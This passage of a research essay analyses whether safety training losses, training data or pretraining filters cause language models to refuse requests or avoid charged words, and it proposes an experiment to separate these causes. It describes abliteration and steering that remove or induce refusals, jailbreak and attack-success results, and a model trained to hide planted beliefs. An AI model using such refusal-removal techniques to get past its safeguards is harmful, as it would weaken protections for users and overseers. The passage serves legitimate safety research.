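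| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Most of the drop in harmful answers had happened by the end of SFT. On SORRY-Bench, the first round of SFT lowered the rate by 30 points, and the second round, on the Instruct data, lowered it by another 6. The later stages made Instruct slightly worse. So for these models, a preference loss wasn't necessary for a large fall in P(comply). We can't tell from the Olmo checkpoints whether a preference loss could have produced the same fall from the same base model.

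Latif and colleagues found that DPO increased the share of harmful answers in both lines, while the developers' scores for the same 7B models rose slightly at DPO. The test prompts and judges differ, and the developers' score may also measure something besides harmlessness. A change of one or two points is too small to hold across benchmarks, so neither result supports a firm conclusion about what DPO did.

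The RL-Zero models offer a more useful comparison because they share a base model and an algorithm but were trained on different tasks, with no SFT or DPO in between. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained to follow formatting instructions gave harmful answers to 10.3% of requests. The rate was 25.7% after training on code, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after general chat. The base model's rate was 39.0%. The chat version may have exceeded it because it had become better at answering requests of every kind.

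Under the same algorithm, changing the task moved the rate by 45 points. This favours the data explanation, but each task also had its own reward. Rewards act partly like data and partly like a loss, because they determine which of the model's answers training makes more likely. The formatting version's low rate also doesn't show that it learned to refuse. It may have given answers that met the format but were useless to a criminal.

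This version also shows that safety can improve with almost no loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues report that it kept 99% of the base model's semantic diversity and gave harmful answers about a quarter as often.

Written reasoning complicates the comparison between Think and Instruct here, although it made little difference to diversity. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of harmful final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points, though the difference for the largest model could be chance. The final Olmo models differ by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Reasoning alone might produce gaps of that size, even if neither the loss nor the data contributed.

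### Refused topics and the data behind them

Safety scores don't show which subjects a model has learned to avoid. Tulu 3, an earlier open model from the institute that made Olmo, allows a direct check because its safety data are public. The data cover 36 topics in ten categories. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched for everything that the 8B version refuses to discuss and compared the results with those topics.

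They report finding 31 of the 36 topics, but their breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83% they give elsewhere. The model refused all 16 topics in the six categories about harm, such as harmful language, misinformation and privacy. The search found 14 of the 20 topics in the other four categories.

The match on harmful topics is less informative than the results for other categories, because nearly any safety-trained model refuses harmful topics. Tulu 3's developers also trained it to refuse requests that are incomplete or that treat it as a person, such as questions about its personal preferences. Rager and colleagues found refusals for all three topics in the incomplete-request category and seven of the eleven in the other. A model would be unlikely to learn these refusals just from learning to avoid harm, so they very probably come from the training examples.

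The six missing topics included sharing a dream, asking for recommendations and asking questions that nobody can answer. Either the model doesn't refuse them or the search failed to find the refusals. The comparison counts how many trained topics the model refuses but not how many untrained ones, so it can't show how far refusal spread beyond the training data.

The result supports the idea that training data determine what a model avoids. It doesn't show how strongly the loss suppresses that content, because Rager and colleagues tested only the final model, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They also measured refusals rather than word choice.

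Rager and colleagues found that fine-tuning a finished model can change which topics it refuses. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B retrained for reasoning. The topics it refused, which included criticism of the Chinese Communist Party, differed substantially from Llama's. The company Perplexity then fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-70B again to remove this censorship. That worked in the full model, but some of the refusals returned when the researchers compressed its weights to 8-bit numbers. Fine-tuning had apparently made the refusals less likely without fully removing whatever produced them. The training data for these models aren't public, so researchers can't match the refusals to training examples, as they can with Tulu 3.

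### Softer words without a refusal

All the safety results so far in this section are about P(comply). Some of the clearest evidence on the wording of compliant answers comes from a closed model. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 599 slurs, insults and slang expressions from dictionaries and found 23,347 sentences containing them in a large web corpus. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each sentence three times. The instruction was only to paraphrase and didn't mention tone.

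GPT-4o-mini refused 232 times in 70,041 attempts, or 0.3%. P(comply) in the first section's formula was therefore almost 1, so nearly all of any softening must have happened in the wording.

To measure the softening, ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of originals and paraphrases as 1 (formal or polite), 2 (informal), 3 (derogatory) or 4 (taboo). They didn't know which sentences were paraphrases.

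| Original sentence | Paraphrases in the same category | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

About half of the taboo sentences became merely informal, but the model didn't treat all offensive words alike. One original question contained a slur for gay men, addressed to the reader, and a crude description of a sex act. The model removed the slur from all three paraphrases but kept the crude description in one.

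Some of this shift would appear with any model. A sentence at the top of the scale can only move down, so disagreement between raters makes taboo sentences look softer the second time. That effect can't plausibly explain a drop of 1.7 steps when polite sentences rose by only 0.16. The paraphrasing itself is a more serious problem, because it requires different words and few substitutes for a slur are equally offensive. A person given the same sentences might have softened many of them too.

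Ferrara and colleagues conclude that alignment training causes the softening, but they didn't compare GPT-4o-mini with its base model or with human writers. OpenAI hasn't released checkpoints from the stages of its training, so outside researchers can't tell whether the effect began in pretraining, in SFT on polite answers or in training on human preferences.

Automatic judges would also have missed much of the effect. The researchers had six open models rate the same sentences. OLMo 2 13B's ratings showed an average change of −0.70 for taboo sentences, less than half the human figure, and even the most accurate model's ratings matched the human ratings on only 52% of sentences. A stage-by-stage study of wording that relied on such a judge could greatly understate the change people would see.

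If other GPT models soften text in the same way, models trained on their output could learn to do it too. The Olmo developers replaced answers from older GPT models in the Instruct data with answers from GPT-4.1, and they removed chat examples marked as unsafe. SFT on softened answers would teach a model to comply in mild language. Forced continuation on the Olmo checkpoints could test this, using sentences where an offensive word is the obvious next word. The test would need to include the base model, in case the word was already less likely there than it should be.

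## Suppression already present before post-training

A word can be rare in a finished model because it was already rare in the base model. Suppose people complete a certain set of unfinished sentences with "bastard" 4% of the time, while the base model assigns the word a probability of 0.5% and the finished model 0.4%. The word was already eight times too rare before post-training, which lowered its probability by only a fifth. Anyone who compares only the finished model with human writing will find the word ten times too rare and may well blame safety training.

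Pretraining can open a gap like this with plain cross-entropy. A model that has learned its training text perfectly gives each word the probability with which that word follows in the text. If developers remove a share d of the passages where the word follows and a share e of the passages where something else does, a word with probability p ends up with

p(1 − d) ÷ [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − e) ]

For p = 4%, a filter that removes 90% of the passages containing the word and 5% of the others lowers the probability to 0.44%. The word becomes nine times rarer, although the model has not been trained on refusals and the loss has no term that penalizes the word.

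### The flinch test

The flinch benchmark on GitHub, mentioned in the first section, comes from Morgin.ai's April 2026 article *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want*. The test covers 1,177 charged words in 4,442 contexts, divided into six categories, and scores each model from 0 (no flinch) to 100. Pythia-12b, an open model from 2023, scored lower than both OLMo-2-13B and the models trained by companies.

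*Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, a short summary of the article, counts seven pretrained models from five labs. It attributes the gap to safety filtering before post-training and quotes the article's claim that a filtered model gives a charged word "a fraction of the probability an open-data pretrain puts there".

The project began as an attempt to make money betting on which words the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, would use. The developers fine-tuned an "uncensored" model on her words to simulate future briefings. One of them, who posts as llmmadness, says that no amount of fine-tuning made the model use her charged words. Taken literally, that would be surprising, because training with cross-entropy on enough examples should make even an unlikely word likely in similar sentences. Too little data or too few trainable weights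 seems a better explanation than a word the model can't relearn.

Morgin.ai's main example is the sentence "The family faces immediate _____ without any legal recourse", where the expected word is "deportation". In the Hacker News discussion of the article, which frontpage reproduces, one reader objected that "financial" is a reasonable next word. A language model predicts each word only from the words before it, in this case "The family faces immediate", so "financial hardship" would fit. The same reader searched the web for those four words and found them followed by "eviction", "grief", "challenges", "financial" and "uncertainty".

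The test requires a justified baseline for how likely the charged word should be. The baseline could come from word counts in human writing, but those depend on whose writing is counted. It could also come from a model trained on open data, but then every model trained on different text would appear to suppress the word to some extent, whether or not its developers had filtered anything.

Another reader asked for a control group of words that no developer would want to suppress, such as "sausage" and "cauliflower". If those also scored above zero, part of the flinch would be unrelated to safety. The Hausa models have the same problem, since a low probability for an insult could just mean that the model wrote poor Hausa.

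Besides filtering, the models also differ in size, age, vocabulary and the kind of text they learned from. gpt-oss-20b isn't a plain base model, because OpenAI released it only after post-training. The effect of size would be easy to check. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Running the test on each of them would show how much the score changes with size alone. The developers also released checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, so the same test could track a word's probability during training.

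The article hasn't gone through peer review. Its ranking is a good reason to measure base models before attributing the suppression to post-training, but it's weak evidence that filtering caused the differences.

### Removing refusals without changing the words

Morgin.ai compared two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, the original and one with its refusals removed. This comparison avoids most of these problems because both versions had the same pretraining. Refusals are usually removed by abliteration, which finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and deletes it. The version without refusals scored slightly higher on the flinch test than the original.

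If the two habits had a common cause, removing one should have weakened the other. This suggests that changing P(comply) in the first section's formula can leave the wording unchanged, so a model sold as "uncensored" may answer every request and still avoid the blunt word.

The test sentences contain no request, so the refusal direction may have been nearly inactive in them, in which case deleting it would do very little. The small rise could be a side effect of editing the model. The result also doesn't show that the flinch comes from pretraining, since post-training could have softened the model's wording through a change that abliteration doesn't affect. Showing that would require a third measurement, on the Qwen checkpoint from before post-training.

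### Base models that refuse

Models can also refuse requests before post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless ones.

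On these averages, post-training lowered compliance about fivefold, from 52% to 10%. If we assumed that base models never refuse, the drop would appear to be tenfold, from 100% to 10%. The exact rates are unreliable because small changes to the prompt can alter a base model's answers a lot, and counting set phrases misses refusals in unusual words.

Kissane and colleagues also tested whether the base and chat models refuse by the same mechanism. When they took a refusal direction from either the base or the chat version and added it to the base models' activations, the base models refused over 88% of harmful requests. Deleting the direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals. For these two, they conclude that chat training mainly strengthens a mechanism the base model already has.

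*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) complicates that conclusion. It tested the reverse transfer, in experiments that included the same Qwen and Gemma models, and found that a refusal direction taken from the base model had only a limited effect on the post-trained model. Post-training may therefore build on the base model's refusals while also changing how the model represents them.

Models trained only to predict text may refuse harmful requests because their training data include ChatGPT's refusals, which had spread across the web by the time developers collected the text for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, although its web data date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its refusals differed from those of the other two models. They were short and blunt, many of those produced by steering claimed not to understand the request,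 and deleting the refusal direction didn't stop them.

In the comments, readers questioned whether the newer models count as base models. Qwen2's developers had pretrained it partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and one reader suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. The reader first guessed that this filtering explained most of the refusals, since a model trained without unsafe answers has few ways to continue a harmful request except to decline. After thinking about LLaMA 1, the reader withdrew this explanation but still attributed the refusals to something in the training data.

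A later test in the same discussion makes it harder to attribute refusals to either chat transcripts or filtering. Pythia-12b refused 13% of the harmful requests. With an introduction that described a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused 100%, although many of these answers claimed to be unable to help. One reader looked for such refusals in Pythia's training data and found none. Another reader's explanation was that assistants in ordinary writing do turn down harmful requests, and that a model would probably predict fewer refusals from a "henchman".

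That account fits the experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues in which base models completed refusals when given the first words. It also means that P(comply) in a base model depends heavily on the character the prompt describes. To measure how much post-training changed this probability, a researcher has to use the same introduction before and after.

### Filtering and rewriting the pretraining text

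To test whether pretraining data cause suppression, researchers have to pretrain several models that differ only in their data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web documents for safety from 0 (safe) to 5, then rewrote unsafe ones to explain the subject with more context. They turned the worst documents into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and into lessons about why the content is harmful. They also scattered a special warning token through unsafe text.

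The rewriting changes vocabulary directly. In one example, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and says plainly that two of the victims are still hanging. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that people "did very hurtful things to others". The rewriting model had instructions to make every sentence safe when read alone. A model that learned about lynching mainly from such text would presumably give blunt words less probability, even in a history book.

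*Safety Pretraining* reports that rewriting made harmful phrases less frequent in the data, but its tests of the trained models measured unsafe answers rather than phrase frequency. Before any post-training, the researchers had the base models complete the beginnings of harmful texts. The ordinary base model gave unsafe completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on the full set of safety data. After instruction tuning that included refusals, all the models had attack success rates close to zero. Two models can therefore look equally safe after post-training even though one gave unsafe completions four times as often before it.

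The difference reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety. They repeated this test with different parts of the pretraining data in place:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe documents | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
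| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

Adding the warning tokens brought the rate down to about 8%. When the researchers introduced the tokens only during fine-tuning, it was about 30%.

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. The paper's explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the safest documents are also less varied than the whole web, and a five-point difference could have other causes.

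The result doesn't contradict the flinch test, because the two measure different things. A filtered model might comply with more harmful requests (higher P(comply)) while using fewer of the words that its training text lacked (lower P(word given comply)). Attack success would mostly depend on P(comply), so removing crude text from the pretraining data could make a model's language more polite without making the model safer.

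Filtering has a clearer effect on dangerous procedures, where the model needs knowledge as well as vocabulary. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* compared models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on topics that could help someone make a biological weapon. A classifier decided whether to remove each document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, but they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. By contrast, a slur takes no expertise to use, and a handful of examples would probably be enough to teach it.

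### Different pretraining, identical post-training

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of pretraining data from that of later training. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and then gave them all the same SFT. They trained one baseline on the unfiltered text. For another, they masked the loss on every document that a classifier had scored as harmful (5.5% of the tokens), which is a form of filtering like the masked version of SLUNG.

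The remaining models were also trained on short first-person reflections, which another language model wrote for about 10% of the documents, half of them harmful and half harmless. In each reflection, it evaluated the passage against a written set of values. One model was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, one only near the end, and one at both times. The loss was always cross-entropy.

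Filtering again made little difference. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, the filtered and unfiltered baselines both ranked learning and creativity highest, while the models trained on reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. Early reflections also lowered the rate of risky choices by 18 percentage points compared with the unfiltered baseline. In a smaller run with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 2 points, so small experiments may miss such effects.

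Refusals depended more on post-training. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in SFT from 0% to 60%. Attack success dropped sharply once SFT included any safety examples and changed little beyond 5%, while the choices in the dilemmas stayed nearly the same. All the models trained on reflections resisted jailbreaks better than both baselines, even when the reflections were added only near the end of pretraining.

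Abliteration, or just changing the label that marks the assistant's turn, made every model vulnerable to harmful requests, but the models with early reflections kept their lead on the dilemmas. This looks like the Qwen result with better controls, although it concerns values rather than the words Morgin.ai measured.

Minder and colleagues disagree with Maini and colleagues about how well safety learned in pretraining survives later fine-tuning. After Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on chemistry lessons, attack success on one set of direct requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the old safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%. Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* models held up much better after fine-tuning on mathematics. This may be because their pretraining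 included explicit refusals and warning tokens, but the fine-tuning data and the tests also differed.

Some of the caution attributed to pretraining can come from a model's SFT data. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues released, refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. When they applied their own SFT to its base model instead, the refusal rate was 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often.

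*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, varied what the pretraining text said about AI systems. Stories of AI behaving badly made the models choose harmful actions more often, and stories of AI behaving well had the opposite effect. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The tests again measured which actions the models chose, and a model can choose good actions while still using coarse language.

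For individual tokens, the best evidence of persistence comes from a side experiment by Minder and colleagues. Both the reflections and the SFT answers cite numbered articles of the written values. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every SFT answer that cited it and counted how often the finished model still cited it. The unfiltered baseline never did, because its training data no longer mentioned the article. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles at 21% of the rate it reached when SFT included them.

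Citations are much easier to count than softened insults, but the same comparison would work for charged words. Minder and colleagues have released their models, data and pretraining checkpoints. Running the flinch test on the filtered and unfiltered baselines, before and after their shared SFT, would show how much of the gap comes from filtering. The baselines don't have the differences in size, age and vocabulary that make Morgin.ai's ranking hard to interpret.

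## An experiment that would separate loss from data

Most experiments so far have changed either the loss or the examples. The Hausa study tested only some combinations of the two, and the Olmo 3 lines differ in data, learning rate and number of examples at once. The design proposed below would fill in the missing combinations. No known study has used the full design to measure the probabilities of transgressive words.

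### A shared starting point

Every run starts from the same open base checkpoint. The 7B base model of Olmo 3 would be suitable, because anyone can search its pretraining data for safety material.

A base model may already have been trained on safety data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) added refusals and rewritten unsafe text after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token pretraining run. Under ordinary decoding, the models were safest when this material was added in the middle. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) placed safety data between pretraining and SFT, then ran SFT without any safety prompts, and attack success stayed low. A model can therefore behave as if it were safety-trained even when its post-training included no safety data, so researchers should run every test on the base checkpoint first.

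### Which stage carries the safety data

The first part of the experiment produces four models, with safety data in neither SFT nor DPO, in SFT only, in DPO only, or in both. One SFT run includes safety data and another doesn't. Two separate DPO runs then start from each resulting model, one with safety pairs and one without. Where a stage has no safety data, harmless examples of the same number and length take their place, so all four models train for equally long.

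The model trained without safety data is a control for softening that safety examples don't cause. It will show whether ordinary instruction data, made up of polite model-written text, already makes a base model's vocabulary milder.

The SFT-only and DPO-only models are still trained on different text as well as with different losses. *SafeEvo* (2026) has the same problem, since its SFT runs use refusals from one safety dataset and its DPO runs use preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. A developer can use the stage comparison to decide where to put safety data, but measuring the effect of the loss alone requires a comparison that keeps the text the same.

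### One set of pairs, four losses

The second part fixes the preference pairs and starts every run from the SFT model that had no safety data. Only the loss changes.

| Loss | Effect on the chosen answer | Effect on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Raises it | Ignores it |
| SFT plus unlikelihood | Raises it | Lowers it, more strongly where its tokens are likely |
| DPO | Raises it relative to the rejected answer | Lowers it relative to the chosen answer |
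| DPO plus cross-entropy | Raises it relative to the rejected answer and on its own account | Lowers it relative to the chosen answer |

SFT plus unlikelihood differs from SFT only by a term that penalizes the rejected text, while DPO plus cross-entropy adds the whole preference term to SFT. Comparing DPO with and without cross-entropy shows how much the result depends on keeping the chosen answer's probability high.

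*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also held the preference pairs fixed when it compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning) on the same base models. PPO scored 2.3 points higher on safety on average. But PPO uses the pairs to train a reward model and then learns from answers that the language model writes during training, so the two methods still trained on different text. All four losses in the table use only the text in the pairs.

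### Changing the text under each loss

The third part trains with the same four losses and the same prompts but changes the answers. Each prompt needs to be one that a mild answer can satisfy, such as a request for a scene in which two sailors quarrel or for a roast of a friend's driving. The chosen answer is either a refusal or a mildly worded response to the request. The rejected answer is either full of slurs and obscenities or clean but muddled.

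Two kinds of chosen answer, two kinds of rejected answer and four losses make 16 combinations. SFT doesn't use the rejected answer, so its four combinations need only two models, and the experiment needs 14 models in total.

Dangerous procedures don't fit this scheme, because even a mild explanation of how to make a nerve agent is unacceptable. For those, researchers could run only the half of the experiment that uses refusals. Kumar and colleagues have released about 11,000 pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, filtered from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

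The answers should differ only in the ways the design intends. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the more the two models that wrote a set of neutral pairs differed in sycophancy, the more that difference showed up in the model trained on the pairs. If a jailbroken model wrote the obscene quarrels and a small, weak model wrote the muddled ones, a difference between the results might come from other differences between those two models rather than from the obscenities.

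One model should therefore write all the scenes. The mild version is an obscene scene with only its charged words replaced, and the muddled version is the mild one with its sentences shuffled. All three versions will then have nearly the same length and vocabulary.

One drawback is that the model may represent a mild scene and its shuffled copy almost identically, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO on similar answers can lower the probability of the chosen one. Researchers should compute every pair's CHES score, which measures this similarity, and keep only pairs whose scores fall in a range that all the datasets share.

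### What to measure

The main measurement is a difference between two falls:

suppression = average of log( p_before(charged word) ÷ p_after(charged word) ) − average of log( p_before(neutral word) ÷ p_after(neutral word) )

Both averages are taken over fixed contexts, and p_before comes from the checkpoint the run started from. Each neutral word should match a charged word in starting probability in that context, number of tokens and part of speech. Starting probability matters because cross-entropy pushes likely words down harder. If a word has several spellings in the vocabulary, the probabilities of all its spellings are summed.

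*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) gives a good reason for subtracting the neutral words. It trained a short prefix to make a model less toxic, using SFT alone, DPO alone, or both. SFT alone left toxicity close to its original level. DPO alone lowered toxicity, but perplexity rose sharply, which means the model was also giving ordinary words less probability.

The same formula works in all three places where suppression can sit:

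- For the openings, researchers record the probability of refusal phrases directly after the prompt.
- For the wording, they supply a compliant answer up to the point where the charged word comes next.
- For ordinary text, they use unfinished sentences from memoirs, court records and medical notes, where the word belongs, and from harassing messages, where it doesn't.

Measuring probabilities is also more stable than counting refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 5% to 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance when only the random seed changed, even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its top token. Some of those switches came from the judge rather than the model.

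Sampled answers are still worth collecting, a lesson Menezes and colleagues draw from their failed DPO runs. They also found that their judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety questions in one benchmark, whichever model had answered, so the average covered only four questions without any warning. Such refusals could easily bias a comparison of obscene answers, so they need a separate column in the results.

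Kumar and colleagues come closest to the proposed measurement for wording. They took 200 unsafe rejected answers and measured how much training lowered the log-probability of the token at each of the first 128 positions. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered it by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. Their method used the same loss and the same pairs, but sorted them from easy to hard and updated the reference model between stages. It lowered the log-probability by 9.0.

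The order of the examples and the choice of reference model can nearly triple this kind of suppression even when the loss formula and training text stay the same, so every run in a comparison should use the same order and reference model. Kumar and colleagues also averaged over all the words in the unsafe answers, most of which are ordinary, so we can't tell from their figures how much further the dangerous or obscene words fell.

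### Finding affected words without a list

Any prepared list will miss words that nobody thought to include. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find words without one. The method runs a fine-tuned model and the model it came from on 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and compares their logits. At each of the first 30 positions in each passage, it picks the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in the fine-tuned model. It then returns the 100 tokens picked most often.

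In one test, the fine-tuning data contained false facts about baking cakes. The logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 random web passages, by an average of 2.94, which makes the word about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit didn't change. The change had therefore spread far beyond text about baking.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been planted with 52 beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and trained further to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52, which is impressive for a single pass with no hints, but an auditor who relied on it alone could miss most of what had changed.

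To look for suppression, researchers would reverse the method and count the tokens whose logits fell most. Kocher and colleagues didn't test this reversal, but they did apply the original method to a model whose developers had trained it never to say a secret word, "smile". The tokens that rose included "photos" and "selfies". Training against a word can apparently raise the logits of related words, so a list of falling tokens would show only part of the training's effect.

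Ranking tokens by how far their logits fall has an advantage over ranking them by probability, as Wang and colleagues did, because a slur can rank as high as a comma if its logit falls as far. In Wang and colleagues' ranking, a comma came third. But ranking by logits can also place junk tokens high on the list, and one of Kocher and colleagues' lists includes the code fragment "addCriterion".

The choice of passages also affects what a search finds. Multilingual text revealed a planted belief about colour words in Spanish, and mathematics problems revealed one about odds. A search for suppressed words should therefore include novels, forum posts and medical notes as well as general web text.

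Kocher and colleagues found that tokens related to pornography often rose when they mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. They suggest that slang in the web text explains part of this, and that instruction training may have suppressed these tokens before the web text brought them back. Running the reversed method on the base model and the SFT model trained without safety data would test whether instruction training suppressed them. Running it on two DPO models, one trained against obscene answers and the other against muddled ones, would show which words were affected specifically by training against obscene answers.

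### Keeping the rest equal

The learning rate is the hardest thing to control. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes. The best learning rate varied with model size, and good settings for one dataset didn't carry over to another. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences between DPO settings, but its task was detecting paraphrases.

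Researchers usually train with each loss at its recommended learning rate. In the sycophancy study, the rates were 0.000001 for DPO, 0.000005 for SFT and 0.000008 for ORPO. Separate rates are fair if the aim is to get the best result from each loss, but an eightfold difference could itself change how far a word's probability falls. Using one rate for all of them isn't neutral either, because the losses produce gradients of different sizes and the optimizer rescales them.

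The best remedy is to run each combination of loss and data at several learning rates and compare the results across all checkpoints. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that longer training could reduce over-refusal while increasing harmful compliance, so the ranking of two methods may depend on when training stops.

Researchers can use the curves to compare models after the same number of updates or at the same distance from the base model, measured as the KL divergence on text unrelated to safety. A loss can suppress more words just by changing the model more, and comparing at equal distance corrects for that. But if changing the model more is how a loss suppresses words, the correction removes part of the effect. Neither comparison is enough on its own, but a result that holds in both would be convincing.

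Answer length needs the same care, since DPO sums log-probabilities over whole answers and refusals tend to be short. Refusals that include an explanation could match the scenes in length. The prompt format should also stay fixed, because Menezes and colleagues found that their model's average confidence in its own tokens fell from 0.66 to 0.35 when they switched to chat formats it had not been trained on.

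Random seeds can produce differences as large as the effects in question:

- Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the same data with the same settings and got a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.
- In *Safety for Whom?*, two seeds differed by up to 8 percentage points on over-refusal but by only 2.3 on harmful answers.
- Over three seeds, the standard DPO runs of Kumar and colleagues had a standard deviation of 10.3 points on AdvBench for Qwen3-8B and 0.2 for Yi-1.5-9B.

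With three seeds and three learning rates, the 14 models require 126 training runs. A laboratory with less money could start with 27 runs by training only three of the models: SFT, DPO against muddled answers, and DPO against obscene answers. Kumar and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card by training only a small set of added weights, though this restriction could affect where the changes end up.

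### What each explanation predicts

The table gives each explanation in its purest form, and the last column covers the case where the loss and the data depend on each other.

| Comparison | Mostly the loss | Mostly the data | The combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT against DPO, muddled rejected answers | DPO suppresses much more | Little difference | Little difference |
| SFT against DPO, obscene rejected answers | DPO suppresses much more | Little difference | DPO suppresses much more |
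| Muddled against obscene rejected answers, both with DPO | Little difference | Obscene answers suppress much more | Obscene answers suppress much more |
| Refusing against mild chosen answers, both with SFT | Little difference | Suppression moves from the openings to the wording | Suppression moves from the openings to the wording |
| Safety data in SFT only against DPO only | More suppression with DPO | Similar if the texts are similar | More with DPO if its rejected answers are obscene |

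The loss explanation in the first section was slightly less pure because it predicted the largest differences for words that occur in rejected answers, which is closer to the last column.

If Lyu and colleagues' theorem describes real training, words late in an answer should keep nearly their original probability under both SFT and DPO, whatever the pairs contain. Kumar and colleagues' figure of 3.3 for positions 20 to 100 suggests that DPO does change these probabilities. But five passes through the data at a fairly high learning rate may exceed the theorem's limit on training. The saved checkpoints would show whether the probabilities of late words stay nearly constant at first and change later.

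### An invented result

Suppose the experiment gives the following values for suppression of wording. The numbers are invented.

| | Muddled rejected answers | Obscene rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DPO | 0.4 | 1.6 |

A suppression of 0.2 makes a typical charged word 18% less likely relative to neutral words, 0.4 makes it 33% less likely, and 1.6 makes it 80% less likely. The two SFT values are equal because SFT ignores the rejected answers.

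DPO with obscene answers suppresses charged words by 1.4 more than SFT with muddled ones. Changing only the loss adds 0.2, and changing only the text adds nothing. The remaining 1.2 appears only when both change, and statisticians call it the interaction:

1.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2

Giving each factor a single share requires dividing the 1.2 between them. If the loss changes first, it contributes 0.2 and the data then contributes 1.2. If the data changes first, it contributes 0 and the loss then contributes 1.4. Averaging over the two orders assigns 0.8 to the loss and 0.6 to the data. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's earnings.

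So the loss would be responsible for 57% of the extra suppression, but this figure depends on choices that have nothing to do with the models. The averaging splits the interaction equally between the loss and the data, and no measurement supports an equal split over any other. The figure also depends on the scale. If the same results were analyzed as probabilities instead of log probabilities, the loss's share would be 62%.

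The result depends most on which loss DPO is compared with. Suppose we keep the same DPO models but compare them with SFT plus unlikelihood, which gives 0.3 with muddled answers and 1.5 with obscene ones. DPO then adds 0.1 with either kind of text, and the obscene answers add 1.2 under either loss. The interaction is now zero, and the loss's share is 8%.

The interaction is useful to a developer because, in this example, switching to DPO achieves little unless the rejected answers contain the words to suppress, and collecting obscene rejected answers achieves nothing unless the loss uses them. From the unlikelihood result, the developer could also conclude that any loss with a term for the rejected text works about equally well.

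Such a result may hold only for fairly common words. Unlike DPO, unlikelihood barely lowers the probability of rare words, so its values for rare slurs might be closer to those of SFT. The test words should therefore cover a wide range of starting probabilities.

Three seeds would be enough to detect an interaction this large but not the small effect of the loss alone. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.24. An interaction of 1.2 is five times that. A difference of 0.2 would need about 18 seeds per model to reach two standard errors.

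### Where the result might not carry over

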